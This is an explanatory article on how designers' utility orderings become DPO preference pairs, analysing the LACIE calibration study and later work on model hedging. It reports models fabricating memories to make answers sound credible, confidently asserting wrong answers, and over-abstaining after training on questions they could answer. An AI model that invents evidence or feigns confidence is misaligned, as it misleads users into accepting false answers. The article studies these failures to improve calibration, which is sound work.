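# Proxy utility orderings in preference optimisation and what answers are worth to users in human-AI teams

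## What is a utility ordering, and how does it become training data?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Developers take two answers to the same prompt, label one preferred and the other dispreferred, and adjust the model so that preferred answers become more likely relative to dispreferred ones. Often people supply the labels by reading both answers and picking one. Developers can also write a rule that ranks answers by what happens when somebody uses them, and use that ranking to assign the labels.

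Such a rule is a utility ordering, which ranks possible outcomes from best to worst without specifying how much better one is than the next. A proxy ordering is one that designers write to stand in for the ranking users would give. *LACIE* (Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence; Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a proxy ordering to improve a model's calibration, which is how closely the confidence its answers convey matches how often they are right. Whether a proxy ordering serves users depends on user utility, which is what an outcome is worth to the person using the model, counting correct results, errors, time and effort.

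### One trivia question, four outcomes

A human-AI team is a person and a model working on one task, where the person decides what to do with the model's answer. A trivia game is about the simplest case. One question in the LACIE experiments was which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from the Coolio song "Gangsta's Paradise". The right answer is *Dangerous Minds*. Before any LACIE training, Mistral-7B, a small open language model, answered *I'm Your Woman* without expressing any doubt.

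A player who doesn't know the answer has to judge a reply mostly by how it sounds. The signals can be explicit, like "I'm 100% sure", or implicit, like an authoritative tone, extra detail, or even a made-up memory of seeing the film in the cinema. The player then accepts or rejects the answer. The player making this decision is called the listener, and can be a person or a second model that simulates one.

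The outcome depends on whether the answer was correct and on whether the listener accepted it, which gives four possibilities.

| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | true accept | false reject |
| Answer is incorrect | false accept | true reject |

A training rule based only on correctness distinguishes the rows of this table but not the columns. An ordering over all four cells also takes the listener into account, so an answer's phrasing matters as well as its content. A reply of "I don't know" falls outside the table because it gives the listener nothing to accept.

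### Ranks and amounts

An ordering needs only two relations, "better than" and "equal in value to", which are also the basic ones in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). People often attach numbers to an ordering. In this ordinal representation, only the order of the numbers carries information, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking of three outcomes as 300, 2 and 1.

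A utility function in the stronger, cardinal sense also gives meaning to the distances between outcomes. The usual way to measure them is to look at choices between gambles, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If someone would give up a guaranteed middling outcome for a gamble between the best and worst outcomes only when the chance of the best is at least 80%, then the middling outcome's utility is four fifths of the way from the worst to the best.

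The trivia game shows why the distances matter. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested their model with people, they showed the players a scoring table: 1 point for accepting a correct answer, 1 point for rejecting an incorrect one, minus 1 for accepting an incorrect one and minus half a point for rejecting a correct one. They used the same ranking for training. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, accepting it scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, and rejecting it scores (1 − *p*) − 0.5*p* = 1 − 1.5*p*. Accepting therefore scores higher on average than rejecting when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%.

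Suppose a false accept loses 10 points instead of 1. The ranking of the four outcomes stays the same, but accepting is the better choice only when *p* is above 88%. Two people could therefore agree on the ordering and still want the same answer treated differently. The actual instructions were looser than the points. Players were told to reject anything less than 50% likely to be right, and nobody's pay depended on the score.

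Even an ordinal representation requires an ordering to be complete, so that any two outcomes can be compared, and transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires further conditions. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on training models from human feedback, thinks that human preference data meet essentially none of these conditions. In *Lecture 8*, he argues that preferences drift while people are labelling and depend on context and framing. A written ranking of four outcomes is complete and transitive by construction, which is surely part of its appeal, but someone has to choose it from 75 possible rankings, including those with ties.

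### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled preferred and the other dispreferred. The prompt is usually written $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ (for "winner") and the dispreferred answer $y_l$ (for "loser").

Annotators can often say more than which of two answers they prefer. For early versions of Claude, Anthropic's annotators compared answers on an eight-point scale to show how strongly they favoured one. But according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces such judgements to a chosen and a rejected answer before training. He also describes pairs that need no annotator. In mathematics, a correct solution is preferred to an incorrect one. If a prompt demands an answer all in lowercase, a few lines of code can check which of two answers complies.

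Accept-or-reject decisions can be used directly as preference data, as in the textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025). In a method like LACIE, the listener's decision about a single answer instead helps determine that answer's outcome, and the outcomes of two answers are compared to label the pair.

To learn from pairs, developers need some account of how preferences arise. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952, which turns scores into probabilities of winning a comparison:

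$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given the prompt $x$. The score $r(x,y)$, or reward, measures how good answer $y$ is as a reply to $x$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the rater prefers each answer half the time. If one reward is higher by 1, the rater prefers that answer 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

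In this model, how much raters disagree determines how far apart two answers are. If 73 raters in 100 pick the first answer, its lead is about 1, and if 95 do, its lead is about 3. A written rule labels every pair of a given kind the same way, so its labels contain no information about how far apart the outcomes are. Human data often lack this information too. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most preference datasets have a single rater per pair or include only the majority's choice.

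### The DPO loss

The older way to train on pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Then they train the language model by trial and error to earn a high reward without drifting too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

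Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the same model before preference training. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the model's answers to them. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised.

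Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that this maximisation problem has an exact solution. The best possible model, $\pi^*$, gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and then divides by a number $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

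$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could give, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Fortunately it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. With the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly. Let $g(y)$ be the logarithm of the model's current probability for answer $y$ divided by its starting probability, that is, of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The loss on one preference pair is then

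$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

and training minimises the average of this quantity over all the pairs in the dataset. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains ground on the dispreferred one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with much simpler implementation and more stable training than the two-stage route.

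At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on any pair is log 2, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss on that pair falls to 0.63 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and to 0.41 when $\beta$ is 0.5. With a small $\beta$, then, the model has to move a long way from the reference before the loss flattens out.

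Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ the model's implicit reward. DPO's updates give the most weight to pairs that this reward currently puts in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate. The Stanford textbook's glossary calls the implicit reward "utility", but it is computed from the probabilities of two models and need not have anything to do with user utility.

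The plain DPO loss has no term for how much better the preferred answer is. A pair that ranks a true accept above a disastrous false accept has the same form as one that ranks it above a mildly annoying false reject. Designers can still give one comparison more weight by including more pairs of that kind, but the ordering doesn't determine how many to include.

### From an ordering to pairs

To build the pairs, designers first sample several replies to each question from the model, with enough randomness that the replies differ in content and tone. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues drew ten replies per question. To judge correctness, they extracted the short answer from each reply, usually one to three words, and checked whether it exactly matched an accepted answer in the trivia dataset. Designers would need another way to judge replies to questions without known answers.

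Then a listener has to accept or reject every reply. A person could do this, but would have to make 100,000 decisions to judge ten replies to each of 10,000 questions. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used a language model as the listener and told it to judge by phrasing alone. The model gave each reply a probability of acceptance, which they converted to a yes or no using a threshold.

With both facts in hand, each reply has one of the four outcomes. Suppose the model produces these four replies to the Pfeiffer question (invented here, though the wrong guesses are close to real ones):

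| Reply | Correct? | Listener | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*Dangerous Minds*. I'm certain of it." | yes | accepts | true accept |
| "Could be *Dangerous Minds*, but I'm guessing." | yes | rejects | false reject |
| "*I'm Your Woman*, no question." | no | accepts | false accept |
| "Some Batman film? I'm really not sure." | no | rejects | true reject |

The designers then compare the replies two at a time and use the ordering to pick the winner. Four replies make six possible pairs. Under the ranks in the players' scoring table, a true accept and a true reject tie, so the certain *Dangerous Minds* reply and the Batman reply don't form a pair, which leaves five. The certain *Dangerous Minds* reply beats the hesitant one, which differs only in tone. It also beats the equally certain *I'm Your Woman* reply, which differs in content. The Batman reply beats the hesitant but correct one because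 this ordering ranks a true reject above a false reject. Ten replies to a question make 45 possible pairs, minus those whose outcomes are the same or tied.

Training uses only the text of the question, the preferred reply and the dispreferred reply. It does not use the marks for correctness and acceptance, so the model can learn the ordering only from thousands of examples of which reply was preferred.

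Lambert uses the term objective mismatch for training on a proxy that differs from what the developers care about. Here, training can fail to match user utility for three reasons. First, the ordering may not match users' payoffs, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues concede that theirs "may not exactly reflect a true user rank ordering". Second, the listener may not react to answers as people do. Third, training may not preserve the ordering. Most of the preference-trained models that Chen and colleagues tested gave the preferred answer the higher probability in fewer than 60% of cases.

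## What ordering did LACIE use, and what did training on it change?

LACIE's ordering is the ranking behind the players' scoring table. It has three levels, with $U$ standing for an outcome's place in the ranking:

$$U(\text{correct, accepted}) = U(\text{incorrect, rejected}) > U(\text{correct, rejected}) > U(\text{incorrect, accepted})$$

The top two outcomes tie because the goal is calibration. In both, the answer's tone led the listener to judge it correctly, even though a listener who rejects a wrong answer still doesn't know the right one.

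Stengel-Eskin and colleagues judge rejecting a right answer to be less harmful than believing a wrong one, and call this ordering a conservative interpretation of calibration. People tend to read a model's text as they would a person's, so they take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge. Zhou and colleagues (2024) had found that users lose trust in an overconfident system and don't regain it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also worry that, over time, people could leave serious decisions to a model and lose the skill to make them.

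### From 10,000 questions to 13,785 pairs

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built the training data using Mistral-7B as both speaker and listener. The speaker answered 10,000 general-knowledge questions from the public TriviaQA dataset. They prompted it for one or two sentences showing how confident it was and why. The researchers told the listener to pretend it knew nothing about the world and to accept any answer that sounded confident.

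The listener was bad at ignoring its own knowledge and accepted most replies it had generated itself. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore replaced the answer in each reply with a placeholder, so that the listener had to judge mostly by the phrasing.

LACIE set the acceptance threshold at 0.66, the listener's median probability in the training data. About half the replies therefore counted as accepted, however many were right. In this dataset, "accepted" means "sounded more confident than a typical Mistral-7B reply". A person with something at stake might set a different threshold.

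The ordering produces five kinds of pair:

| Preferred reply | Dispreferred reply | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| correct, accepted | correct, rejected | tone |
| incorrect, rejected | incorrect, accepted | tone |
| correct, accepted | incorrect, accepted | correctness |
| correct, rejected | incorrect, accepted | correctness and tone |
| incorrect, rejected | correct, rejected | correctness, with the wrong answer preferred |

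In the last row, both replies sound unsure, and training favours the one with the wrong answer. This makes sense for calibration, because an unsure tone suits a wrong answer better, but someone who mainly wants correct answers has no obvious reason to want this preference.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues reduced every kind of preference pair to 2,757 examples, the number in the rarest kind, for a total of 13,785. This balancing also determines how strongly training discourages each outcome, without using any estimate of how much either mistake harms a user. A false accept is the dispreferred reply in 8,271 pairs, or 60%. A false reject is dispreferred in 5,514 pairs and preferred in 2,757.

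### Results with the simulated listener

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used DPO to train Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, each in a base version and a chat version already tuned to follow instructions. They tested the models on 1,000 new trivia questions, with Mistral-7B as the listener throughout.

LACIE reports five measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher acceptance probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the listener's probabilities and how often the answers are right. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the listener accepts. The abstention rate is the share of replies that give no answer, such as "I don't know".

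The comparison also includes a "truthful" baseline, a model trained on pairs that prefer correct answers to incorrect ones and ignore the listener.

| Model | AUROC | Calibration error | Precision | Recall | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B base, truthful | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 8.9% |
| Mistral-7B base, LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 25.3% |
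| Llama3-70B chat | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 2.3% |
| Llama3-70B chat, LACIE | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 4.6% |

Before training, Mistral-7B sounded about equally sure whether it was right or wrong. Training on correctness alone (the truthful baseline) hardly changed that, while LACIE made wrong answers sound much less sure. Across the three base models, LACIE raised AUROC by an average of 20.7 points and precision by 18. Its AUROC was 13.3 points higher than the truthful baseline's, which is good evidence that the listener's decisions improved the training data.

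For Mistral-7B, training cut the number of wrong answers the listener accepted from about 250 to 109, but it also cut the number of right answers accepted from about 370 to 252. The listener therefore accepted about five fewer right answers for every six fewer wrong ones. False rejects rose by half, from about 115 to 173. Whether this is an improvement depends on what each outcome is worth to the user.

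After training, Mistral-7B's accuracy over all questions fell from 55% to 45%, but it stayed at about 60% on the questions the model still answered. Much of the drop came from abstention. A quarter of the trained model's replies contained no answer, although the training data included no abstentions. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded these replies from the calibration error and reported their frequency separately.

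The abstentions fell mostly on hard questions. Where the LACIE model abstained, the base Mistral-7B got 33% of the questions right, compared with 62% elsewhere. But the LACIE model abstained on about a quarter of all questions, so out of 1,000 it withheld an answer on about 84 that the base model would have got right. For example, when asked which US number one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*, the base model gave three titles, including the correct one, "Upside Down", while the LACIE model replied that it wasn't familiar with her work.

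The figure was worse for the base version of Llama3-70B, where the untrained model had been right on 47% of the questions on which the trained one abstained. After LACIE training, the chat versions of the two Llama models abstained far less often than the base versions and had much higher recall, at 0.83 and 0.87 against 0.37 and 0.40. Training still lowered the chat versions' recall, which had been 0.98 for both, and it improved their precision less than it did for the base versions.

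A simple prompt did surprisingly well on the largest model, Llama3-70B, without any training. The prompt, published by Tian and colleagues in 2023, asks a model to state a confidence score along with its answer. It gave a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.98, with no abstentions. Training the base version with LACIE gave a precision of 0.84 but a recall of only 0.40. The prompt's AUROC of 0.69 was well below the LACIE base model's 0.80, though level with the LACIE chat model's. A user who cares about getting correct answers might reasonably choose the prompt.

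Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, without training on any of them. They scored the replies with other language models. Truthfulness rose from 0.27 to 0.39 with the truthful baseline and to 0.55 with LACIE. Informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.97 with the baseline and to 0.90 with LACIE. "I don't know" generally scores zero for informativeness, so abstaining lowers that measure.

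All the trivia results are weakened by the use of one model to label the training data, help choose which version of the trained model to keep, and serve as the listener in the test. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with Llama3-8B as the listener, AUROC rose from the untrained model's 0.54 to 0.65, instead of to 0.74. This suggests that some of the gain depends on the choice of listener.

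### The human study

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then replaced the simulated listener with people. They took 100 trivia questions, half of which the base Mistral-7B model had answered correctly, and collected one reply to each from the base model and one from the LACIE-trained model. Five workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, accepted or rejected the replies, which the instructions said came from a teammate. The researchers removed replies to questions whose answers the workers already knew, leaving 79 from the base model and 78 from the LACIE model.

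| | Base model | LACIE model |
|---|---|---|
| True accepts | 31 | 30 |
| False accepts | 32 | 17 |
| False rejects | 6 | 7 |
| True rejects (the remainder) | 10 | 24 |

The workers accepted 47% fewer wrong answers, and precision rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Unlike the simulated listener, they accepted almost as many right answers as before.

The drop in false accepts is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Workers accepted 32 of the base model's 42 wrong replies (76%) and 17 of the LACIE model's 41 (41%). If every decision were independent, a rough 95% interval for the drop would run from 15 to 55 percentage points. But the decisions weren't independent, because only five workers made them all. Different workers also judged the two models' replies to each question, so one unusually trusting worker could have shifted the result.

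The evidence that training didn't make workers reject more correct answers is much weaker. They rejected 6 of 37 correct answers from the base model and 7 of 37 from the LACIE model. By the same rough calculation, these results are compatible with a change in the rejection rate between a 15-point fall and a 20-point rise. Recall with the simulated listener had dropped by 21 points, and a study this small could easily miss a loss almost that large.

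To qualify, workers had to pass a test of four examples, two with confident replies and two with unconfident ones, in which the decision to accept or reject was supposed to be obvious. This presumably excluded people who react to tone in unexpected ways. The workers also had LACIE's ordering in front of them as a scoring table, so the experiment can show that careful readers make fewer false accepts under that ordering, but not that they would have chosen it themselves. Scoring the same decisions under other payoffs would be a separate analysis.

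### Limitations that the authors state

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that their ordering may not match users' own ranking, and that a method built for a particular setting would have to reflect what the outcomes are worth to listeners there. They add that their preference for false rejects over false accepts may not suit applications where usability matters more than safety.

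Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also note that the trained model often stresses how easy a question is, which users may find "annoying or offputting". For example, when asked in what month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered December, gave its confidence as 100%, and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The answer is correct and the tone is likely to get it accepted. The ordering counts only correctness and acceptance, so it does not penalise rudeness if the listener still accepts the answer.

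The same goes for invented evidence. Before and after training, the models sometimes supported an answer with a made-up memory, such as learning about an event at school. LACIE should make such stories rarer in wrong answers, but in right answers, a story that persuades the listener helps produce the preferred outcome. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues suggest that designers could penalise these stories when building the preference pairs.

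### Do current models hedge when they are wrong?

The problem LACIE addressed is still there, although its models are at least two years old. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question both in full and with a key detail missing. The prompt asked for accurate, concise answers and didn't mention confidence, so any hedging was unprompted.

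The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 60.8% to 82.5% across the models. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but hedges were too rare to be of much use, and wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

These figures depend on what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues grouped words like "likely" with plain statements in a middle category, which they counted as unhedged. They also tested no proprietary models. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on MRI physics and scanner operation, offers some evidence on such models, since its test runs included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across 5,460 free-text answers from four models, hedging had no reliable relation to error (AUROC about 0.50).

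Models may use hedges consistently but in their own way, so that "perhaps" always goes with the same degree of doubt even if people read it differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 11 datasets and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more replies to the same question and counting how many contradicted the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all sentences containing a given hedge.

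Within one dataset, the average for a hedge predicted GPT-5's confidence with a typical error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but on other datasets the error rose to 0.26. Most models' hedges kept a fairly similar order from task to task, but much of that similarity came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So a user may learn something from whether a model hedges, but can't rely on its choice of words to tell mild doubt from serious doubt.

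Better placed hedges seem to help people. In an experiment with human participants, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) used an oracle to add hedges to all of an AI partner's wrong turns and none of its correct ones. Participants then accepted 34% of the wrong turns, down from 59%, and their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty fell on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones, and produced no significant differences in acceptance. These results fit the LACIE study, where people accepted fewer wrong answers when the model expressed doubt mostly about its wrong answers.

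### Later calibration training and CATTO

More recent methods mostly train a model to state a confidence that matches its accuracy, with no simulated listener. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training Llama-3-8B this way. The training moved many wrong answers from high to low stated confidence, and answer quality stayed the same or improved slightly.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses preference pairs, as LACIE does, but builds each pair from a single output that lists several claims with a confidence for each. It corrects any confidence that doesn't fit the facts and treats the corrected output as the preferred one. Both outputs make the same claims, so the model can learn only about confidence from the pair. LACIE's pairs are separately sampled replies, which can differ in content, length and style as well as in how sure they sound.

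DPO doesn't improve calibration by itself, so the content of the preference pairs matters. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), ordinary supervised training gave Qwen3-4B well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. The dispreferred answers in those DPO pairs were randomly chosen wrong labels or, for trivia questions, empty strings, so no correct answer was dispreferred for its tone. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) traces similar overconfidence to reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers, and proposes training accuracy and calibration as separate objectives.

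Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, tackle the problem inside DPO. Because the DPO loss only compares two answers, it puts no direct limit on how large or small the model's probabilities become. CATTO, short for Calibration Aware Token-level Training Objective, adds a term that does. A token is a word or piece of a word. At each token, let $c$ be the probability the model gives to its top choice, $p^*$ the probability it gives to the correct token, and $p'$ the probability of the strongest competitor. CATTO estimates how likely the model is to be right and compares that with its confidence:

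$$\tilde z = \sigma(p^* - p'), \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{cal}} = \tilde z\,(1-c) + (1-\tilde z)\,c$$

A binary correctness label would give training no gradient, so the method uses $\tilde z$ instead. It averages this term over the tokens of both answers, replacing $\tilde z$ with $1-\tilde z$ for the dispreferred answer, and adds the result to the DPO loss with an adjustable weight.

For a fixed $\tilde z$, the term is linear in $c$, so it pushes confidence up when $\tilde z$ is above one half and down when it is below, and doesn't settle at $c = \tilde z$. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration, and the case for CATTO depends on its measured results.

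Parikh and colleagues tested CATTO on Qwen3-4B with five datasets. Plain DPO raised calibration error on four of them compared with supervised training alone, but by less than 2 percentage points. The increase was larger when they trained on one dataset and tested on another, reaching almost 6 points in one case. When training and test data came from the same dataset, adding CATTO to DPO cut the error by 2.2 to 7.6 points, leaving it between 15 and 26 points. Accuracy changed by −1.3 to +3.2 points.

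All five tasks involve choosing a label, such as one option in a multiple-choice question. The confidence is a probability inside the model, whereas users read only the wording of an answer. CATTO has no listener and Parikh and colleagues ran no study with people, so their results don't show whether people would accept wrong answers less often. The added term also doesn't change the preference labels, so any mismatch between the ordering and what users want remains.

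## How much of the ordering survives training?

Even if the designers' ordering exactly matches the one users would give, training can lose part of it, starting with how much worse one outcome is than another.

Take two preference pairs for a model that answers medical questions. In one pair, the preferred answer gives the right dose of a drug and the dispreferred answer gives a fatal dose. In the other, both answers are right but the dispreferred one is a bit long-winded. At the start of training, DPO gives both pairs the same weight. To see why, let $m = g(y_w) - g(y_l)$ be the lead that the preferred answer has gained over the other since training began. The slope of the DPO loss is

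$$\frac{d\,\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{dm} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

and it determines how hard training pushes to widen that lead. Before training, $m$ is zero for every pair, so the push is $\beta/2$ for every pair. It weakens as the lead grows, in the same way for the fatal dose as for the long-winded answer.

The ideal end point of training doesn't separate them either. Chen and colleagues worked out where perfect training on a pair would end if a share $\alpha$ of raters preferred $y_w$:

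$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is 0.5, 60% agreement among raters multiplies the starting ratio by 2.25, and 90% agreement multiplies it by 81. If all raters agree, the ideal ratio is infinite. A written rule ranks a given pair the same way every time, which has the same effect as unanimous raters, so the ideal ratio is infinite for both the fatal dose and the long-winded answer. Using several human raters would only partly help, because they can also agree unanimously about something trivial.

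### Ten answers, 29 pairs

The loss contains no amounts, so the number of pairs of each kind takes their place. As an illustration that doesn't use LACIE's data, suppose a model gives ten replies to one question. Four are correct and accepted, one is correct and rejected, four are incorrect and accepted, and one is incorrect and rejected.

Of the 45 possible pairs, 12 contain two replies with the same outcome, and another four are ties under LACIE's ordering (a correct accepted reply against an incorrect rejected one). That leaves 29 strict preferences. The last column of the table shows the case where the model is right just as often but mostly sounds hesitant, with only one of the five correct replies and one of the five incorrect replies accepted.

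| Preferred reply | Dispreferred reply | Mostly confident model | Mostly hesitant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, accepted | incorrect, accepted | 16 | 1 |
| correct, accepted | correct, rejected | 4 | 4 |
| incorrect, rejected | incorrect, accepted | 4 | 4 |
| correct, rejected | incorrect, accepted | 4 | 4 |
| incorrect, rejected | correct, rejected | 1 | 16 |

In more than half of the confident model's pairs, both answers sound sure and the right one is preferred to the wrong one. In more than half of the hesitant model's pairs, both answers sound unsure and the wrong one is preferred to the right one. A false accept is the dispreferred reply in 24 of the confident model's 29 pairs and 9 of the hesitant model's 29. The ordering and the accuracy are the same for both models, so the difference comes entirely from how sure each model sounded when the designers sampled it.

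LACIE avoids this accident by using equal numbers of each kind, but a designer who thought a false accept was ten times as bad as a false reject would have no particular reason to do the same.

### Why DPO can reverse an ordering

The counts would matter much less if the model could satisfy every pair at once. DPO's derivation assumes something close to this, since it starts from an ideal model that can assign any probability to any answer. A real language model computes all its probabilities from one shared set of parameters, so a change that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

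Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO does when the model can't represent the true rewards. They proved that, with preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, minimising the DPO loss gives the implicit reward

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{a,a'} n_{a,a'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{a,a'} \,\|\, p^r_{a,a'}\big)$$

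Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards the model can express, and $n_{a,a'}$ is the number of pairs that compare answers $a$ and $a'$. The true probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $a'$ is $p^*_{a,a'}$, and $p^r_{a,a'}$ is the probability that reward $r$ implies. The divergence $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart these probabilities are. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, the sum can reach zero whatever the counts are. Otherwise training ends in a compromise that depends most on the comparisons with the most pairs.

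Their example has one prompt and three possible answers, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, with all three answers equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes answer 1 more likely and answer 2 less likely, while answer 3 always stays between them. The model therefore can't rank the answers in their true order, in which answer 2 is best and answer 3 is worst.

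| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 2 | 0 | |
| Probability before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| After DPO, unbalanced pairs | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.895 |
| After DPO, balanced pairs | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

In the unbalanced data, 5 pairs compare answers 1 and 2, 5 compare answers 2 and 3, and 50 compare answers 3 and 1. Answer 1 usually beats answer 3, so those 50 pairs raise $\theta$, which also makes answer 2, the best of the three, the least likely. The average reward is then lower than before training, even though the labels follow the true rewards. If the other two counts stay at five, the loss starts to favour answer 1 over answer 2 once more than about 18 pairs compare answers 3 and 1.

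With ten pairs for each comparison, the best answer becomes the most likely and the average reward rises, but the worst answer is still more likely than the second best. Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant, AuxDPO, that adds an adjustable offset for each answer during training and reaches an average reward of about 1.20 with either set of counts. They write that it keeps the correct ordering, but its final probabilities of 0.19, 0.51 and 0.30 for answers 1, 2 and 3 also rank the worst answer above the second best. No training method could correct this in a model with only this one adjustable number.

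The older two-stage method would also raise the average reward here, provided its reward model is accurate, because it maximises that average directly. The example has one parameter, whereas a language model has billions, and the theory behind the example assumes that training keeps the model close to its starting point. So the example proves that DPO can reverse an ordering, but we can't infer from it how often this happens in practice.

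Something similar could affect LACIE, whose ordering is only achievable if a model has some idea which of its answers are right. A model with no idea could only make all its answers sound more confident or less confident. Two of LACIE's five kinds of pair would not affect its tone, because both replies sound equally sure or equally unsure. Of the other three kinds, one favours the more confident reply and two favour the less confident one. LACIE uses equal numbers of each kind, so 2,757 pairs would favour confidence and 5,514 would favour doubt. Mistral-7B had a better idea of which of its answers were right, but the imbalance may help explain why it became so hesitant after training.

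### Do trained models rank the pairs correctly?

A direct check is the trained model's ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the dispreferred one. On one dataset of held-out pairs, Chen and colleagues found ranking accuracies of only 40% to 42% for four preference-trained models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT.

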